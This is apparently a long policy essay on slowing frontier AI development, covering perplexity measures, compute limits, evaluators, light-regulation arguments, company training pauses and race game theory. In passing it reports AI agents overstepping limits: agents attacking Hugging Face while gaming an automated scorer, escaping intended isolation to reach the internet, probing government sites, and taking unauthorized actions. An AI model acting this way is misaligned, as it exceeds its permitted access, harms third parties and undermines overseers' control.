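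The scores give Amodei's claim about speed some support. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI's pre-training barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a great deal from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and again in the next internal model. This does not prove that AI agents caused the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that measurement problems explain the change.

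### What perplexity misses

The same curve shows the measure's main weakness. OpenAI's models became far more useful between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but perplexity reflected almost none of this improvement, because it came from post-training and from models that reason before they answer. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

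Kaplan compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o1. Both have a loss near 0.904, but Anthropic's internal index of capability puts them at 127 and 142.5, so a limit on loss would have treated two unequal models the same. Kaplan also warns that if companies capped only pre-training, they would expand reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path". The July incident makes this plausible, since the agents went to great lengths to satisfy an automated scorer.

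Companies also cannot compare their scores directly. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each one tests on its own data and divides text into fragments in its own way, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, not their heights. Developers could agree on a common test, but it would work only as long as nobody trained on its text.

Even a perfectly comparable score would not settle the hardest question, where to put the limit. When OpenAI published its curve, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on it. Companies can say what a model with a loss of 0.76 turned out to do, but they know much less about what one at 0.70 would do, so a cautious limit would have to be well short of the level people fear.

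Perplexity could still serve as one warning sign among several, and Ajeya Cotra of METR called it "a natural metric to track". But a pacing agreement would need at least one other measure that covers reinforcement learning.

### Missing numbers and enforcement

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to one that did not. They give no date either. The education technology writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, more bluntly describes their proposal as a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". That fairly describes its present effect, because no one has set a limit yet, though companies could agree on one later.

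The complaint applies less to Amodei, who has specified his speed limit in days and wants it in law. Dean and Larsen (2026) try to quantify a broader slowdown in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They suggest that companies log what all their chips are doing and reduce the share used to improve capabilities. In their example, that share falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. The company could keep earning money and would have compute left for safety research.

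Such a rule depends on what counts as capabilities work, and companies would have an incentive to relabel that work as something else. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count too much than too little. The simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does, but they propose a narrower one so that companies can spend the remaining compute on safety and customers can keep their access to models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do. They accept that the boundary will be fuzzy. These proposals show that a slowdown can be specified numerically, but somebody with authority over the companies would still have to choose the number.

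### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, does not think Amodei should set the pace of frontier AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to go public at the time. He expects the company to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way.

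Karpf's most specific criticism is of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but banks accept those supervisors because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also sees a problem with pay, since he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator paid a fifth as much as the company's employees would eventually apply to join them, and one paid the same would probably depend on the company's funders. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to act as a check on Enron.

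He overstates his case when he claims that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In September, Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at other companies, and his November principles would make them a legal requirement. But a legal requirement would not settle who pays the evaluators or whether they may later work for the companies they inspect. METR's investigation at OpenAI is mixed evidence on evaluators' independence. Its staff published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, but they depended on the company for access and for permission to publish some details.

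### Whether the measures are enough

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with more of the plan. He supports leaving states free to pass stronger laws and keeping companies liable, and he thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. He objects to the underlying belief that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small, which he says Amodei asserts without arguing for it. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

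If he is right, Anthropic's commercial success is part of the problem. A company that competes for the lead encourages its rivals to go faster as well as to copy its safety practices, and Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". He also concedes that a company can set an example from second place, though he thinks the leader has more influence. As evidence, he says rivals become interested in a practice once job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. Companies may well copy one another in this way, but Mowshowitz thinks the standards they would be copying are too low, and they would be racing to build models that need higher ones.

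## The case for letting companies and open-source developers proceed

Opponents of both a halt and a mandatory slowdown mostly favour light regulation. Under this approach, companies would make voluntary commitments, disclose some of what they do and pay for the harm they cause, but they would not need anyone's approval to train or release a model. President Donald Trump's administration broadly takes this view, as do many investors, many open-source developers and some academics who doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea. Their reasons vary a good deal, and a reader may find only some of them convincing.

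### The White House's response to the September appeals

Amodei published his essay on pacing on Saturday 12 September, and Trump dismissed its warnings the next day. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he called them exaggerated and blamed unidentified "negative forces". He said the United States could "put guardrails" on AI, but that it was leading China and had to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium for the same reason and wanted technology companies to lead in making AI safer. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that Trump wrote on Monday that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

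David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He wrote that he could not see what they saw in their laboratories and would support a decision to be responsible. But he refused to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" or let an approval process replace product liability in return for a slowdown (Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026)). In an interview that week, he said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026)).

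Sacks wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for the leading companies to agree not to build it, but antitrust law exists to prevent this kind of agreement between competitors to hold back a product. Altman thinks companies can do a good deal without an antitrust exemption, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he did not want to wait for one, or for legislation, before addressing safety. That is reasonable for measures a company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators, but it does not help much with a joint limit on the speed of development.

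On 29 September, Trump had the leading companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that he called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism. Sacks took the Accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also signed. He said that "trust and innovation are not in conflict", a view that supporters of strict rules could share.

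The administration has sometimes intervened in AI development. In the spring, Trump delayed an executive order on voluntary reporting of advanced AI releases because he did not want to threaten the American lead, and the White House later issued a slimmer version. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that in June the White House forced Anthropic to cut off access to one of its most advanced models. The Commerce Department ordered the company to get US approval before any foreign national used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). So the White House does not always object to prior approval, since it imposed that requirement on a single company by order, without waiting for Congress.

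### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed academic case for light regulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed most of the economy, but over decades and with people in control. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products by businesses and the public. Adoption is usually slowest, because a hospital or bank has to reorganise its work before a better model makes much difference.

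The view that AI is a normal technology does not require AI progress to stall. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that readers who came to agree because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood the view.

Slow adoption also does not protect anyone from misuse, since an attacker can use a new model immediately. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They argue instead that AI can help defenders at least as much as attackers if society prepares. They call this resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, laboratories that make synthetic DNA would screen their orders, and experts would use AI to find security flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids before criminals did.

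They contrast resilience with "nonproliferation", which means limiting who can get powerful AI through licences or bans on open-weight models. They still support some rules, including transparency requirements, whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports.

Resilience needs a competent government, a weakness that Kapoor and Narayanan partly concede. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and small utilities have to act on the advice they get. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the federal government "isn't exactly well known" for this, and that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the debate support. If a country followed their advice against restrictions but never invested in resilience, it would lack both forms of protection.

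They have also said what would change their minds. Narayanan told a machine learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement (Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*). Amodei thinks that process is starting. In a September note responding to Anthropic's published figures on its own automation, Narayanan wrote that a year earlier many people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached that point, but they ship software only moderately faster. He expects automation to speed up research only moderately too, because people will still do whatever work between tasks can't be specified well enough to hand over.

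*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports early tests in which AI agents wrote research papers and expert reviewers clearly rejected them. But models are improving quickly, so this result may not last long. The researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly.

### Would restraint only move the work elsewhere?

Trump and Johnson argue that if American companies hold back, Chinese companies will take the lead. Narayanan and Kapoor focus more on how knowledge spreads. They argue that many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, that the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling, and that criminals will ignore a licensing rule. Nuclear weapons were easier to control because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such bottleneck for AI and expect restrictions to delay the spread of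 a capability by a few months at most.

The argument is more convincing for capabilities that already exist than for new ones. Followers can copy methods and distil existing models cheaply, but they would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. Sacks seems to assume this when he tells Anthropic and OpenAI that they are the frontier, since recommending restraint to them would make little sense if others would simply do the work instead.

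Even a short delay may be worth having. Helen Toner agrees that limiting the spread of AI would not work for long, but she points out that this "doesn't help at all with the underlying problem". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she proposes building defences between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its arrival on ordinary computers, which she says is often only a couple of years. Her estimate is longer than Kapoor and Narayanan's partly because they count the time until an open-weight model catches up, and that model may still need a data centre to run.

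Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would test whether rivals will keep developing AI rather than assume they will. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China were determined to race, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing the race.

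### Rules written before the harm

The policy analyst Adam Thierer has argued since his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* that people should be free to try new technologies by default. He thinks governments should step in early only if someone can make a strong case that a technology will cause serious harm, and should otherwise deal with problems as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that rules written in advance work poorly for AI, since most of the risks are unknown until people start using a system. For instance, a law might classify all of insurance as "high-risk" and put the same burden on software that reads scanned forms as on software that decides claims.

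The best historical example for letting developers proceed is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, tried to require a back door for investigators and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Officials feared that criminals would hide their messages. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one, because some rules help innovation. For example, commercial use of small drones grew rapidly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear requirements in 2016, because businesses then knew what was legal.

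The July attack on Hugging Face supports both sides. A law requiring safety tests before release would have missed the model most responsible, so Thierer could fairly say that lawmakers would have targeted the wrong thing. But the attack is also evidence against waiting to regulate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, such behaviour "would lead to immediate shutdown and redesign". OpenAI's agents did something quite similar, and the company was slow to realise it.

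Correcting mistakes afterwards also works only if people survive them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled the question. They would not base policy on estimates such as Christiano's one in ten, because there are no similar past events to check them against. This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but a weaker reason to do nothing until better measurements arrive, since people who track asteroids plan how to deflect them before one hits.

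### Regulating uses instead of models

A related argument is that harm comes from what people do with AI, and that the law already covers most of it. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster used a chatbot. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 and 2024 that governments should regulate applications and leave research and development alone. Kapoor and Narayanan object that limits on what companies may release put the burden on toolmakers and the public rather than on the people who cause harm. They consider a biological attack no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since controls on dangerous materials and equipment would help whether the attacker used AI or the internet.

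Sacks relies on product liability, and told the companies that they would face "massive" exposure if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. Liability spares regulators from having to guess in advance what will go wrong, and gives the company, which knows its models best, a reason to find out. The European Union is also strengthening liability. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person must show that the software was defective but not that its maker was careless. However, the EU is using liability in addition to regulation under its AI Act.

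Liability on its own has several problems. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it is often hard to prove what caused a harm and unclear how existing liability law applies to AI. A company also cannot pay more than it owns. If a group of agents did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as Amodei fears, many victims would get nothing, and a company that knows this has less reason to be careful than if it had to pay for all the damage. The July incident also fits poorly with the idea that harm comes from how AI is used, because nobody used the agents to attack Hugging Face, though a court could still hold OpenAI responsible for running the tests.

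Finally, an injured person can sue only over something they know about. Sacks admits that he doesn't see what the companies see in their laboratories, which is an argument for making them disclose more.

### Who can afford to comply

Large companies can hire lawyers and safety teams to meet complicated rules. A start-up may not be able to, and a volunteer who shares a model for free almost certainly cannot. Strict rules may therefore protect the large companies they are meant to restrain. In 2025, when Anthropic supported California's SB 53, a transparency law for AI developers, Sacks accused the company of "regulatory capture" (using regulation to shut out competitors) and of undermining start-ups with exaggerated warnings, The Decoder reported.

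Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with annual gross revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic supported this exemption and had proposed an early version of it. The exemption largely addresses the complaint about start-ups, but not Sacks's September complaint about a cartel, because an agreement among leading companies to slow down could protect their position even if it cost small firms nothing. Supporters of pacing need someone outside the industry to set the terms, and that arrangement is close to the approval regime Sacks opposes.

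Narayanan and Kapoor focus more on the risks of everyone depending on the same few models than on start-ups' profits. One flaw in a model could then expose thousands of products at once, much as computer worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows. Concentration would also hurt safety research, since only a few companies' employees could study the most capable systems closely.

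### Open models

Supporters of open release think that models anyone can download do more good than harm. LeCun has argued that these models keep a few companies from controlling what everyone sees and learns through AI. Outside researchers can inspect them, and security teams can use them without a company's permission. Security specialists have for years had programs that find software flaws automatically and outperform people at it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that these programs became mainly tools of defence, even though anyone can download them. Defenders had an advantage because they could examine their own systems more deeply than attackers could.

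Hugging Face, for example, relied on an open-weight model for its investigation in July. But that model was Chinese, which illustrates the worry behind the Trump administration's policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, includes a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. The government wants "leading open models founded on American values" (quoted in FedScoop, 2025) and expects that such models could become global standards in business and research. Under the plan, developers decide whether to release their models openly, but the government promises a supportive environment for those who do.

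The plan also directs federal agencies to cut regulations that "unnecessarily hinder" AI and suggests that states with "burdensome" AI laws could lose some federal funding, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2025).

The plan's case for openness is about national influence, so it is narrower than LeCun's. An American model that the whole world builds on serves that purpose, but so would discouraging Chinese models. Openness also conflicts with the aim of staying ahead of China, because Chinese developers can download American open models like anyone else. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reports that some members of the administration were concerned about this when the plan came out. More recently, the commentator Anton Leicht has written in *Locked Down* that American officials are "flirting with restrictions on open source". The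 White House's support for open models may therefore depend on how dangerous those models turn out to be.

Narayanan and Kapoor's support is also conditional. They acknowledge that open releases could make a superintelligence harder to control if their view of AI is wrong, and they recommend pursuing openness "cautiously" while preparing to change course. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no common standard for when a developer should release an advanced model openly. It proposes deciding model by model, with tiers of openness that depend on the results of a risk assessment.

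### What delay would cost

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the most sweeping version of this argument in a 2023 manifesto, where he wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths. He also called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", which *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) quotes as an example of treating AI as more than a technology. Trump expects AI to surpass the Industrial Revolution and has promised not to "stifle" it.

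If AI speeds up the search for cures, a delay will cause deaths, which supporters of a pause have to count. The number depends on what is holding medicine back. Kapoor and colleagues note that AI may well speed up drug discovery but that clinical trials take years, and they want to make trials faster. While trials remain slow, a pause at the frontier would do less harm, because researchers could keep using existing models and new drugs would still have to wait for trials. If benefits arrive slowly because institutions change slowly, somewhat slower progress in models delays them by less. The normal technology view thus weakens Andreessen's argument, even though both lead to light regulation.

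Even enthusiasts disagree about whether moving fast is the best way to get AI's benefits. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues that frontier development should slow down because slower progress would be smoother, and therefore faster in the long run.

### What the arguments predict

Most of these arguments make claims about the world that could turn out to be wrong.

| Argument | What it predicts | What would count against it |
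|---|---|---|
| Restraint moves the work elsewhere | If the leaders slow down, rivals reach and pass the same capabilities within months | Rivals slow down too, or fall behind without the leaders' models to copy |
| Early rules aim at the wrong things | Serious incidents mostly fall outside the rules that lawmakers wrote beforehand | Existing rules catch dangerous behaviour before it does damage |
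| Harm comes from uses | Someone misused a system in nearly every serious case, and courts can make those responsible pay | Agents that nobody directed cause serious harm, or the damage exceeds what companies can pay |
| Heavy rules protect incumbents | Small developers close or stop releasing models after a law takes effect | Small developers carry on as before, especially where the law exempts them |
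| Openness helps defenders | Defenders fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them after a strong open release | Successful attacks rise and stay high after such releases |
| Delay forgoes benefits | New treatments and economic growth arrive later when frontier models improve more slowly | Trials, regulation and slow adoption hold the benefits back regardless |

Part of the case depends on values, which evidence can't settle. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who firmly holds this principle will want a very high standard of proof before a government stops anyone from training a model. Supporters of a halt can reply that people exposed to the risk of a catastrophe without their consent also lose some freedom.

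Accepting one of these arguments also doesn't require accepting the others. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, rejects their main premise but argues that their policies may be right anyway, because the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries develop better attacks. Amodei accepts that a pause is infeasible and that delay has costs, but he still wants binding rules.

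Someone who wants to protect small firms and keep open models legal can also support such rules for a few large developers. A law requiring Anthropic and OpenAI to admit evaluators would not burden volunteer developers. Large companies that release open weights, such as Meta and Alibaba, are harder cases because the rules would also apply to their open models. One way around this is to regulate what companies do internally. Narayanan thinks fully autonomous self-improvement may be a better target than compute thresholds, and a rule against it would not affect people who only download models.

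An opponent of even that rule has to argue that rivals would overtake the companies it binds, that lawmakers cannot yet define what it forbids, or that the threat of lawsuits will make companies careful enough without it.

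## Whether companies can stop on their own

Anthropic and OpenAI had both already slowed down when Sacks told them in September that they could do so without anyone's permission. Each company stopped part of its training in the summer of 2026 after its agents took unauthorised actions, and each held back training again in the autumn. No law required any of these stops, so they are the best available evidence of what companies will give up voluntarily, which so far has been weeks of training time.

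### OpenAI's slowdown in July and August

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how staff then reviewed this work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume. Some of it restarted under new controls, while other work needed further changes.

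OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, and it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Smaller training runs continued, partly to check how the models behaved. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates the two-week pause to late July, so the pause had probably ended before the public heard about it. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave neither a start date nor a date for returning to its normal pace.

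OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause. One was the attack, and the other was its new model Astra, which it decided on 7 August might have reached the critical level of cyber capability at which it had promised to halt development. TechSpot raises the question of how much Sanders influenced the decision, since he had threatened Senate action about a week before the announcement. His threat can hardly have caused the pause, which began in July, but it may have encouraged OpenAI to publicise it.

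The commitment delayed Astra only briefly, and OpenAI began releasing it less than four weeks after that decision. Fortune notes that it was the first model the company had rated critical. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks, and the company will have to keep supplying that power after every run has restarted.

### OpenAI's stop from 20 September to 1 October

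On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agent off the internet. Kahn thinks this suggests the August security measures were insufficient. OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to stop all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The decision did not cover less capable models.

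*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". To test its defences, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, with internet access barred. The full pause was somewhat shorter than 11 days because OpenAI had at first stopped only one run.

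OpenAI decided for itself that it had met its conditions. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

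OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge. If it does, short stops to fix specific problems will become a routine part of development. These would be useful, but they differ from the moratorium that campaigners want.

### Anthropic's summer pause and winter delay

In mid-August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, Axios reported. About two weeks later, the company disclosed that it had paused some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused reinforcement learning on unreleased models in higher-risk environments, or practice settings, for several weeks. Anthropic also suspended outside cyber tests of those models and, briefly, its own tests.

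Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September, while some high-risk environments remained paused pending manual review or better monitoring. The pause followed incidents that Anthropic had disclosed in July. It was probably still under way, or had only just ended, when the company said it had no need to slow down, though outsiders could not have known that.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and each team could return to its old job only after meeting set security criteria. These criteria define the end of the reassignment more clearly than a date would, although Anthropic wrote them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the two companies' pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

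No incident prompted Anthropic's second stop. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company also adopted, as an experiment, its 14-day wait before using any model that "advances the frontier" to build stronger ones.

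Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a batch of models and would now use its chips for post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a public deception. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could settle the question if they can see how the company uses its chips.

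Even a genuine six-week delay may have little effect on the pace of AI. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that it will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of the company's research continues, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect. They expect the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps to it as AI takes over the work. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These forecasts come from an uncertain model, but the difference makes sense because the wait would affect every new generation, while the six-week delay affects one run.

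### Delays for other reasons

Google, Meta and xAI also had delays in 2026, but the explanations were about performance or infrastructure. Those delays are weak evidence of whether companies can restrain themselves, because a company loses less by holding back a disappointing model than by holding back one it believes would beat its rivals.

A shortage of computing capacity can also look like caution. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra had strained its computing capacity. Around the same time, Altman told staff about a possible safety pause coordinated with rival companies.

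### Why each company races

Altman had a good reason to want rivals to join. In a simple hypothetical, two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for a company, counting both profit and safety.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
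| **A races** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B slows down, A gets 6 by slowing down and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing down and 3 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each by slowing down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty can change the result. Suppose the companies agree to slow down, inspectors catch a cheat half the time, and a cheat who is caught loses 5 points. The average penalty for racing is then 2.5 points. Against a rival that slows down, racing now earns 5.5 points and slowing down earns 6. Against a rival that races, racing earns 0.5 and slowing down earns 1. Each company therefore does better by slowing down, whatever the other does. Without a penalty, racing gains 2 points in either case, so the average penalty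 has to be more than 2. If inspectors caught only one cheat in five, the average penalty would be 1 point and both companies would still race.

Verification alone can be enough if the companies are sufficiently afraid of the race. Suppose the danger reduces the value of racing ahead of a slower rival from 8 to 5. A would now rather slow down if it were sure that B would too, but it would still race if it expected B to race. If p is the probability that B slows down, A compares:

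slowing down: 6p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5p

racing: 5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 2p

Slowing down is better for a company only if its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Even a company that wants a joint slowdown will therefore race if it thinks that chance is only 50%. Reliable inspections could raise its confidence above two-thirds without any fines.

OpenAI describes its own position in similar terms. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the company's argument that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, and reports that OpenAI saw its own pause as a competitive disadvantage. But a company's public support for a joint slowdown does not show which game it is playing. In the first table, each company gains 5 points when its rival slows down, whether or not it slows down itself, so even a company that intended to cheat would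 call for restraint.

A company may also have an unselfish reason to race. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, imagines a company that believes AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company leads the race and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone would look irresponsible to that company. But several companies can believe this about themselves at once, and most of them must be wrong.

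### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a more detailed race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, companies choose how careful to be, and the first to build a very powerful AI determines what happens next. The assumptions are:

- Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely.
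- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
- The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity, and at e = 1 a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

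Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by d and has a safety level of s. The second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. That is worthwhile if s − d is greater than (1 − e)s, the value of letting the leader win, where e is the level of enmity. The leader can prevent this by keeping its safety at d/e or lower. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), its safety can be at most 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls by half, the maximum rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%.

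The next table applies the model with μ = 1 and e = 1, and gives the average chance of disaster.

| What teams know about capabilities | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own | 50% | 80% |
| Everything | 67% | 83% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams to an AI race can increase the risk, especially when taking risks matters more than skill (a low μ in their model). This is because with more teams, the best two are usually closer together, and each team is less likely to win by being careful.

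More surprisingly, they also found that the risk rises when teams know where they stand. If two teams know they are level, each can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so they cut their precautions until almost none are left. If a team doesn't know where it stands, each cut improves its chances only a little. A team that learns it is far ahead can be careful and still win, but on average the added risk from close races outweighs this benefit.

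This is a reason to worry about companies publishing precise measures of their progress, as OpenAI did with its perplexity scores, but not a reason to oppose inspections. The teams in the model learn about each other's capabilities, but they cannot make an agreement, so they have no use for information about each other's precautions. In the two-company example, that information makes a joint slowdown possible. The model also assumes a single race that one team wins outright, whereas real companies compete repeatedly and can lose customers if their products are unsafe.

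### Investors and stock listings

Anthropic's shares began trading in November, less than two weeks before Amodei disclosed the pretraining delay. When a publicly traded company falls behind, it has to justify that to shareholders, who may care more about next year's revenue than about the risk of a catastrophe. Nolan describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as trying to appear careful without slowing down so much that they lose customers to a better model.

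The Next Web points out that Anthropic, which had held back its strongest model because of safety concerns, brought out a version of that model just four days before it filed for a listing. The timing does not prove that the listing caused the release. OpenAI, by contrast, said it would not go public in 2026 while its safety work continued, according to ABC News. That removed the pressure of a listing, at least for a while, but OpenAI still has investors and must pay for its chips.

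A stock market listing could also make promises of restraint somewhat more credible, because shareholders could sue Anthropic if it misled them about a six-week delay. The threat of a lawsuit would discourage false claims about a pause, but it would give the company no reason to begin one.

### Competition law

In the two-company example, the companies could solve their problem by signing a contract with inspections and fines. Competition law makes this risky for real companies. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and people who join the most serious kinds can go to prison.

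Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could argue that, unlike the carmakers, they would be holding back a danger to the public rather than a benefit. A court might accept this argument, but no company could be sure of that in advance.

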